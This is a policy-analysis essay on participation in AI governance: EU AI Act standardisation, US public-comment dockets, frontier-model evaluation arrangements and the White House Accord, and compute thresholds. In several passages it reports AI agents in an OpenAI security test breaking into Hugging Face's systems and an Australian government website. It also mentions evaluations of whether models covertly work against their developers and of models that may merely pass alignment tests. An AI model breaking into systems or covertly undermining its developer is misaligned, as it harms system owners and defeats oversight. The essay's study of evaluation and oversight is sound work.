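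Standards on management systems already work in this second way. One interviewee told Gornet that ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to define its performance requirements and show that it has met them, but sets no thresholds. Kris Shrishak, who took part in standards work for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can tick all the boxes and still cause harm.

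Several interviewees blamed industry for such vagueness, but Gornet heard similar arguments from civil society. Industry experts wanted companies to be free to set their own thresholds. Civil society representatives thought that only a democratic legislature should decide how far to protect a right, and that standards should make companies document and disclose what they do. Both positions lead to a standard about procedures. Some computer scientists and small companies, however, wanted more precise instructions.

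Definitions can also hide a choice about values. The expert who worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC's definition of risk would have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against profit. Nobody in SC 42 had challenged it until JTC 21 considered using it to support a law.

In the accounting disputes, most of the ideological politicians fell silent when the argument turned technical. In JTC 21, consumer and worker representatives joined a technical committee because its work concerned rights, and Gornet's interviewees found them unusually active for a software standard. A technical setting therefore does not by itself keep out people who care about the consequences, but it does favour those with an employer or a grant to support them. The general public has had no comparable way to take part.

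### The code of practice for general-purpose models

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for the Act's duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The Commission instead refers developers to a voluntary code of practice. It presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but developers who follow the code gain no presumption of conformity.

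The Commission received 430 submissions on the code, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in helping to write it. The Commission appointed chairs from outside the AI companies, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Developers also met the chairs and vice-chairs in workshops that other participants did not attend.

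Shortly after the first draft came out in November 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that the developers would do most of the work in these workshops. The developers' separate access does not prove that the chairs gave way to them. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman was examining possible gaps between the final code and the Act, including on reporting energy consumption, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

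### The timetable in late 2026

The Commission first wanted the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. Gornet's interviewees had expected this, because a standard can take up to five years and JTC 21 had worked for about a year before it saw even a draft of the Commission's request.

Some members also suspected large companies of stalling. One said a company could spend three hours on a paragraph and keep objecting until the other experts gave up. Large companies have a plausible motive, because most AI systems can be sold without common standards, whereas telephone companies need them so that their phones can connect. Harmonised standards are also most useful to small firms, which can't easily pay to prove compliance in another way. None of this shows how much of the delay was deliberate.

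The delay gave legislators a reason to reopen the Act, and industry then took part more openly. A group of member states led by Germany, with support from industrial federations, wanted AI in products such as machinery, medical devices and toys to come under each product's own safety laws. Talks failed over this in April 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), the deal of 7 May made an exception only for machinery. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July, days before the original rules for many high-risk systems would have applied.

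| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, at first without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent; duties to mark AI-generated content for certain systems already on the market |
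| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in areas such as employment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Apart from EN 18286, all the standards the Commission had requested were still in development in October 2026. In late 2025, the risk management group was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, and the cybersecurity group had started rewriting its entire text after the Commission found problems with it.

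EN 18286 was cited almost nine months after its public enquiry ended. At that pace, a standard whose enquiry ends after early March 2027 will be cited too late for the December deadline, and that cutoff doesn't include any time for companies to apply the standard.

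## Who answers when US agencies ask for comments on AI rules?

Anyone may comment on a proposed US regulation without joining a committee or paying a fee. Agencies publish most of the comments they receive, so it is much easier to see who takes part than in Europe's standards committees. But business can look like the largest group or a small minority, depending on how researchers treat short comments.

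### Proposed rules and requests for information

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency making a binding rule generally has to publish a draft, invite comments and answer the significant ones when it issues the final version. Lawyers call this process notice and comment. The draft, the comments and the final rule go into a public file called the docket.

A request for information commits an agency to much less than a proposed rule does. It contains questions instead of a draft rule, and the agency doesn't have to respond to the comments it receives. In January, NIST asked about the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It said only that responses "may inform" its work (Federal Register, 2026).

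The best-known AI dockets are requests for information or similar inquiries, except for a 2024 proposed rule on reporting large training runs. A comment on a request has little chance of changing anything binding, so firms have less reason to spend money on it.

### What happens to the short comments

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 AI dockets from 10 agencies. The researchers chose only dockets that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. These dockets held 13,698 comments. To study the evidence people give regulators, the researchers dropped 10,452 comments of less than two pages, then removed unreadable files, supplementary attachments and near-duplicates, which left 2,664 comments.

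Individuals wrote 8,327 of the short comments. The data don't identify who wrote the other 2,125, most of which were about a paragraph long. So individuals sent at least 61% of all comments the agencies received. But business is the largest group in the final sample, with 709 comments, which are 27% of the sample and only 5% of the original total.

Short comments seldom cite anything, so dropping them makes sense in a study of citations. Tran and colleagues also point to earlier research in which mass campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules. But people who send short comments have still taken part, so the final sample can't show how many people participated.

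Even the original total of 13,698 leaves out many comments. The Copyright Office's 2023 inquiry into AI received 10,371 comments, according to IPWatchdog's *Using AI to Analyze the Sentiment of Public Comments on AI* (2025). The White House (2025) published over 10,000 on its AI Action Plan, a statement of the administration's priorities. Together these two dockets exceed the original total, so at least one must be missing from it or only partly included.

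### Who cites the most evidence

Tran and colleagues used language models to extract the citations from each comment, then estimated how many a comment of typical length would contain, depending on who wrote it. The last column below multiplies each ratio by their estimate of 4.0 for business.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | 95% range | Expected citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |
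| Civil society | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
| Government | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | – | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society groups cited every kind of source at least twice as often. Businesses mostly cited websites, a broad category that includes news stories, company blogs and some technical reports.

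Trade associations cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as businesses did, and government documents 2.3 times as often, but cited research articles at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms describe their own experience and leave the legal argument to their associations. This would save money, since members can share one set of lawyers. But the researchers did not check which firms belonged to which associations, so the pattern could have other causes. If they are right, a study of firms alone will underestimate how well industry argues its case.

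Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone show little sign of the information capture that Wagner described. Their measure is only partly suited to that question, because a firm can describe its own test results in great technical detail without citing anything.

Holding length constant also leaves out volume, which is central to Wagner's argument. In their model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4. A business comment twice as long as a civil society group's would therefore contain about as many citations but give the agency twice as much to read. The comparison shows whose comments are densest in citations, but those commenters may not supply the most material.

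### Organisations that cite themselves

In an earlier study of public health consultations, food companies referred to their own evidence more often than other commenters did. Tran and colleagues expected the same of AI companies but found no reliable difference between businesses and the other groups. Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation at least once.

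The top 38 commenters produced 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, an average of 55 each. Thirteen of them were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. Tran and colleagues infer that any risk of information capture through comments comes from this small set of organisations rather than from industry as a whole.

Self-citation is weak evidence of capture, though. An organisation that has run the only tests of some system has to cite itself. The researchers could also identify authorship more reliably for research papers than for websites, so they may have missed more self-citations by businesses than by universities. Of the citations businesses made to their own research, 64% were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

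### A much larger study of all federal rules

In the same month, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) interpreted their data in *DOCKET* as support for information capture. They collected 42.3 million comments on federal rules of every kind from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. Their breakdown by type of commenter covers about 8.3 million of these. Individuals wrote about 7.7 million, or 93%, and industry wrote about 164,000, or 2%.

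A language model then labelled the main concern of each argument. This was economic costs and benefits in 63% of arguments from industry, legal authority in 67% of those from law firms, and safety in 39% of those from labour unions. Individuals' arguments were more varied, with 35% about the environment, 20% about health and 12% about fairness.

Spangher and colleagues connect this to information capture because agencies have to weigh costs and benefits under an executive order and can lose in court if they ignore a legal objection. Industry and law firms therefore concentrate on arguments that officials can't easily dismiss. This plausibly gives them an advantage, but the figures don't show that it changes what agencies decide. Companies would write mainly about costs even if agencies ignored them, just as unions write about safety. An economic argument isn't necessarily technical either,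 since a worker who says a rule will eliminate their job is also making one.

### Do the two studies conflict?

| | Tran and colleagues | Spangher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI, including many requests for information | Federal rules on all subjects |
| Comments analysed | 2,664 | About 8.3 million in the comparison of groups |
| Short comments | Excluded | Included |
| Near-duplicates | Removed | Grouped, so that a campaign counts once when software extracts arguments |
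| Trade associations | Separate from business | No separate group |
| Measure | Number and type of citations | Main concern of each argument |
| View of information capture | Little support from comments alone | Support |

The two papers' conclusions conflict, but both sets of figures could be correct for the same comments, because a company can write almost entirely about costs and still cite few sources.

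The two studies' most comparable measures concern the use of science. Spangher and colleagues found that 14.7% of industry's arguments were mainly scientific or technical, compared with 3.0% for advocacy groups. But Tran and colleagues found that civil society groups cited research articles about 3.4 times as often as businesses. Civil society may be better at research in AI than in other fields, or companies may save their technical evidence for binding rules and send shorter, more general answers to requests for information. Comparing the same firms' comments on both would test the second explanation.

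Tran and colleagues provide better evidence about AI because they studied AI dockets. But neither study directly tests information capture, which would require showing that long or complex filings drove other groups away, or that an agency gave way because it couldn't check the filings.

### Do agencies act on what they receive?

Early research on US rule-making found little sign that business had more influence than others. Later studies with more data, including Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, disproportionately influenced final rules. Tran and colleagues also describe newer work by Alexander Love on 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments led to no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups only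 to reject their suggestions. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court.

Spangher and colleagues are more optimistic about the influence of comments. They examined 1,000 cases in which software had linked a comment to part of a final rule. The agency appeared to adopt the comment's wording in 11% of cases where it had changed a provision and 26% where it had added one. These rates don't apply to the average comment, since the sample contains only linked pairs. Similar wording also doesn't prove influence, because the agency may have already planned the change or heard the idea from someone else.

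For AI, researchers have mostly had to compare comments with policy documents. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used software to find the main topics in comments on the AI Action Plan. Individuals worried about AI's effects on people's lives, while other groups wrote more about developing the technology. The plan mostly matched the private sector's concerns.

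That match could exist without any influence, because the administration already favoured rapid development. The plan also left out some of the organisations' common requests, including copyright guidance, federal privacy legislation and safeguards for high-risk uses, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Individuals fared even worse, because nearly all of the more than 9,000 had raised copyright.

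Other governments have had similar difficulties. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares AI consultations in Australia (510 submissions), the United States (326) and Colombia (73). Individuals sent 74% of the US comments and 36% of the published Australian submissions. In Colombia, 58% of responses came from academics, although the form made it hard to tell whether people were writing for themselves or for an organisation.

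How each government ran its consultation may explain some of the differences. Colombia accepted responses for just over a week and didn't attach the draft policy to its announcement. Australia allowed two months and held roundtables and an online town hall. The aftermath of Robodebt, a scandal over automated demands that welfare recipients repay money, may also have made Australians more willing to respond.

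Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. The evidence is strongest for Colombia, which published its final policy six days after the consultation closed and kept the draft's structure and content. The responsible US agency did not show how comments had affected its report, though it may have used them. The evidence is weakest for Australia, whose government published a summary of people's concerns, replied to particular submissions and set up a temporary expert group, as some had requested.

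Some US officials now report on the comments they receive, too. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, summarises the answers to NIST's questions about AI agents. The summary shows that someone read the answers, but not that the answers changed NIST's guidance.

### Do technical dockets attract different people?

If the accounting pattern holds for AI, dockets about measurements and methods should attract mainly specialists with a commercial stake, while dockets about jobs, copyright or rights should also attract people who comment on principle. No study appears to have tested this across AI dockets, but the number of comments varies widely. NIST's request on agent security received just over 80 substantive comments (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026, *Securing AI Agent Systems*). The Copyright Office received more than a hundred times as many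 comments of all kinds.

That contrast doesn't show that people commented out of principle. Most commenters in the copyright docket were individuals, according to KTVZ's *Please regulate AI*, but many creative workers had an income to protect. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical comments, one from a self-described artist in the animation industry and one from the owner of a small animation business. Both say that AI companies took their work without paying and are now competing with them. Counting all individuals as disinterested citizens would misclassify such comments.

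Two requests from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises on technology policy, allow a closer comparison. In 2023 NTIA asked how to hold AI systems accountable. Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?*, an analysis by an AI company that had also commented, counted 1,262 individuals among about 1,450 commenters. In 2024, in the US docket that Aaronson and Moreno studied, NTIA asked about open model weights, the trained numbers that a developer publishes so that anyone can run its model. This subject is narrower and somewhat more technical, though it also raises broad questions about safety and competition.

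Individuals' share fell from 87% to 74%. The table excludes individuals and shows the mix of organisations, calculated from the two sets of counts.

| Type of organisation | AI accountability, 2023 (186) | Open model weights, 2024 (85) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms and industry groups | 45% | 46% |
| Nonprofits | 41% | 20% |
| Universities and research groups | 15% | 29% |
| Other | – | 5% |

Business's share hardly changed between the two dockets. The research groups' share doubled and the nonprofits' share halved, but Aaronson and Moreno counted think tanks as research groups, while Imbue may have counted some of them as nonprofits. There is therefore no sign here that business comes to dominate when the subject becomes more technical, but two dockets coded by different people are not enough evidence to be sure.

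The 2023 comments differed by group. Corporations and industry groups generally favoured self-regulation, while nonprofits and academics wanted enforceable standards. Imbue notes in a separate analysis that individuals wrote about job loss and copyright much more than about discrimination or uncontrollable systems.

Researchers could test this pattern with little work using NTIA's request for comment on open weights, which contained 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions. Most people answered only a few. Researchers could label each question as technical or about consequences before reading any comments, then count how many commenters from each group answered it. Everyone who commented had heard about the request, so differences in publicity couldn't explain the result. The test would miss people whom the technical questions had discouraged from commenting at all.

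To find those people, researchers would have to compare many dockets, including the short comments left out before. They would need to account for press coverage, the time people had to respond and whether the agency was proposing a binding rule. They should also report each organised campaign both as one comment and by the number of people who joined, since counting it once obscures public involvement and counting every participant can make one campaign outweigh all the other comments.

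Language models will make such counts harder to interpret. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) point out that the models could help ordinary people understand and answer dense policy documents, but could also give experienced commenters a further advantage. Spangher and colleagues asked several models, of which GPT-5 was the strongest, to comment on proposed rules. Most agreed more with government and industry commenters than with unions, and telling them to write as a particular group did little to change this. Newer models may do better, but a rise in comments from individuals will no longer be clear evidence that more people have views of their own to express.

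Researchers would also need a substitute for voting scores to measure commenters' ideology. Campaign donations could provide a rough measure for some people, but companies' ideology would be hard to separate from their commercial interests.

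## Who decides how frontier models are tested and audited?

In the United States, outsiders usually need the developer's permission to examine a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) before its release. Commenting to an agency doesn't get them that permission. Developers and a few evaluators have therefore privately settled most questions about testing, often one contract at a time.

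### What an evaluation standard has to fix

A testing standard has to specify what testers measure, who they are, what they can see, and which results require someone to act. Reporting is probably the easiest part to agree on. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological abilities, including what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. Staff of METR and SecureBio, two nonprofits that evaluate models, helped write the proposal.

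Finding out whether a model might try to escape human control is much harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled method exists. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it.

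An evaluator's access to records can matter as much as the choice of test. Suppose an evaluator reads 300 records of a model at work, drawn at random from 100,000, and finds no misconduct. The evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 100,000 records contain misconduct, but that could still be nearly 1,000 records. If the developer picks the 300 records, the evaluator learns almost nothing about the other 99,700.

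Even a well-informed evaluator may disagree with the developer about whether a result calls for action. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered the use of AI to do AI research, and METR reviewed that part with access to a private version and other internal data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold can't trigger anything automatically if experts with much the same data disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

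### The evaluators and who pays them

Developers test their own models and decide who else can test them. The two main government evaluators are NIST's testing office, CAISI (now CAISSI), and the UK AI Security Institute. Both are taxpayer-funded and work with developers under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes over a year of work with CAISI on what OpenAI's models can do in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. CAISI also found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. Public funding doesn't guarantee that evaluators can publish their work, since the administration curbed CAISI's publications in June.

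METR is the best-known private evaluator. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts model access and free usage from the companies it evaluates, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains. Its donors include the UK institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

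Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more conventional arrangement, in which Anthropic pays it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

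A donor-funded evaluator still depends on developers for access to their models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In the inequality pB + V > C, the developer sets much of C for anyone who wants to test its model.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three researchers from nonprofits investigate, two from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received more complete records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

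The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt, who later wrote that these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Better access would not have solved this problem without more time or more people.

METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also disclosed that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected their judgment as they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is rare direct evidence that dependence on access can influence an evaluator that takes no money from the company.

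More admissions of misbehaving models followed, including a break-in at an Australian government website. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes public worry about catastrophic risk after details of the attack came out. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter limits on AI. One poll can't show how much opinion had changed, and former AI company employees were also issuing public warnings at the time. But the incident was much easier for non-experts to follow than a dispute over benchmark scores.

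It also put pressure on the companies. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day.

### The White House Accord

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, apparently in response to cybersecurity risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But he had also dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a hoax, and elections were due in November.

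On 29 September, after a White House lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Eastland's Bloomberg report, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, describes the accord as an attempt to answer public concern while avoiding new government rules.

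The accord has four layers of controls. The administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and set the first dates, Reuters reported, citing a White House statement.

| Layer | What the company undertakes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for unintended access to computer systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
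| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the reports from inside and outside | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that misses a date faces no penalty, and no agency is responsible for supervising compliance. An article in the National Law Review points out that the accord also leaves open who qualifies as independent, how auditors should test, and whether anyone must publish the results. Under the accord, the signing companies have promised to meet regularly and write the standards themselves, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that somebody else wrote.

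Such agreements between competitors can raise antitrust problems, and Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. That risk could lead companies to adopt standards independently. The accord leaves room for legislation "over time". The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, contains many of the same ideas. California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois has passed an audit law.

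Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to use an outside evaluator before they signed the accord. Earlier in the year, they joined Google and Meta in a pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The accord was probably a bigger commitment for Nvidia and SpaceX, which did not take part in the pilot.

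In Eastland's account, executives, the president and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attended the lunch. The account mentions no evaluators, consumer groups or members of Congress. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, did not sign the accord. The White House statement in December also listed only officials and the six companies. Some evaluators had met CAISI separately, so officials may have heard their views, but those meetings gave the evaluators no say over the accord's text.

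### Who can see what, and who can publish it

Because the accord contains no rules on access, each developer negotiated its own. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

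Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October. It told Reuters that the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators already known to the company controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports. Reuters published its story the following week, so the story can't explain the change, but an open letter from evaluators had already made the issue public in September.

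Under the resulting terms, announced on 15 October in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR employees got company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Apart from these limits, Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

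Anthropic created three tiers of access for outside evaluators and decides who moves up. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticise in public. The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR is its only member so far, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

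Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to the report, METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

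That report is an imperfect test of the October terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, whereas the October announcement limits redactions to narrow, predefined categories. McCandlish also described the work as separate from the new programme. METR's pilot report from the spring covered four developers and contained few redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The extent of the problem may therefore depend heavily on the subject of the report, since Anthropic would lose more by revealing how it speeds up research than by revealing how a monitoring system failed.

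In September, OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that it chose four areas for them to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a limited assignment and much less access than an employee. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

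| Evaluator | Developer | Assignment | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto, but narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Testing models and safeguards | Still under discussion in September |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer; six people for four months | Redaction of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
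| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with the company's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may say so. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can ask for others. None of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages, and none has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

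Critics compared this with Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak has a grievance, but he also knew how such work goes, having been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Such standards are indeed lacking, but a company can grant the access that its chief executive offered without them.

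Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio don't say in their accounts whether OpenAI pays its assessors. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. An assessor may have a conflict of interest if its client wants to buy it, even if it never takes a fee.

### Did the experts make the subject ideological?

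Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out, often by estimating probabilities, how their money and careers can do the most good. Some of them concluded that advanced AI could cause human extinction and began working on AI safety when the field was small. Many safety evaluators have ties to the movement. Eastland writes that its supporters generally favour slowing AI development, and that administration officials distrusted the groups best suited to evaluate models because of those groups' ideological leanings. At one point, these ties threatened to make outside evaluation unacceptable to Trump.

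If this is right, ideology entered the debate in a way not seen in the accounting disputes. Few politicians can judge a test for covert misbehaviour, but any of them can form a view of the people who run it, which takes very little time or expertise. Ideology can then affect a technical debate without anyone first turning it into a debate about consequences.

The evidence is limited. Eastland's report doesn't name the distrustful officials, and Sacks, the one critic it does name, made a different objection. He dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", which is a complaint about methods. Someone could reject a weak test regardless of the tester's beliefs. Cotra also considers the science immature, but wants more published evidence so that better methods can develop.

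The administration endorsed outside evaluators in September despite the distrust. Public alarm may have outweighed it, or officials may have felt safer because the accord lets companies choose their own auditors, including large commercial ones. Private records of the talks might show why. It would also help to see whether companies that want to please the administration avoid evaluators with ties to the movement when they hire auditors by 31 December.

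METR's published work is not always alarmist. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found that Anthropic's public report understated how much research was speeding up. A firmer test of bias would be to give the same model and data to evaluators with and without ties to effective altruism and compare their conclusions.

Other critics think METR is too friendly to the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Disclosing these ties helps readers judge METR's work but doesn't remove the ties. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can withdraw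 any authority it grants METR.

Evaluators have responded by asking for fixed conditions. In the September letter, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In October METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Such rules would protect sympathetic evaluators from pressure and make it easier to challenge hostile ones.

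When a company redacts the evidence behind a conclusion, readers have to decide whether they trust the people who reached it, so the evaluators' beliefs and friendships matter more. Replacing nonprofits with commercial auditors would not solve this problem, since readers would have to trust a firm that the developer pays.

### Did participation widen?

After the break-in, many more people joined the argument over whether AI companies need outside scrutiny. The president took it up, voters told pollsters what they wanted, state legislators passed laws, and California sued OpenAI. This fits the pattern in accounting, where politicians step in when they can see the consequences.

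Far fewer newcomers gained a say in how to test models. Accenture joined, and Anthropic began talks with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had broken into. Most of the other evaluators already specialised in AI safety, and the letter with more than 200 signatures came from researchers. Worried voters had no obvious way to influence which training run METR would examine or what Apollo would count as covert behaviour.

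Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts that business loses power as public attention grows. Companies did make concessions after July, including METR's right to publish without Anthropic's approval. But they kept control over whom to invite, and got a White House accord that leaves the standards to them. We can't tell whether attention weakened the companies or whether they used the accord to prevent something stricter, because we don't know what officials would have demanded if the public had paid less attention.

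A wider group may still be heard. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under four senior officials that is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The companies' minimum internal standards are due the day before.

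## Who shaped the rules on reporting training compute?

Legislators can use a compute threshold without a reliable test of what a model can do. Developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, so they know early whether a legal duty will apply. But someone still has to choose the threshold, and few people know what it measures.

### Estimating training compute

Engineers use a simple formula to estimate the operations, mostly additions and multiplications, that go into training a language model:

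C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N, which brings the total to about 6N operations per token.

| Model | Tokens | Operations | EU line (10²⁵) | US state line (10²⁶) |
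|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| 1 trillion parameters | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |
| 1 trillion parameters, 100 billion in use for each token | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |

The last model has a common design in which each token passes through only part of the network, so N counts only the parameters each token uses. Its developer could advertise a trillion parameters while the model's training compute stayed far below the American reporting threshold.

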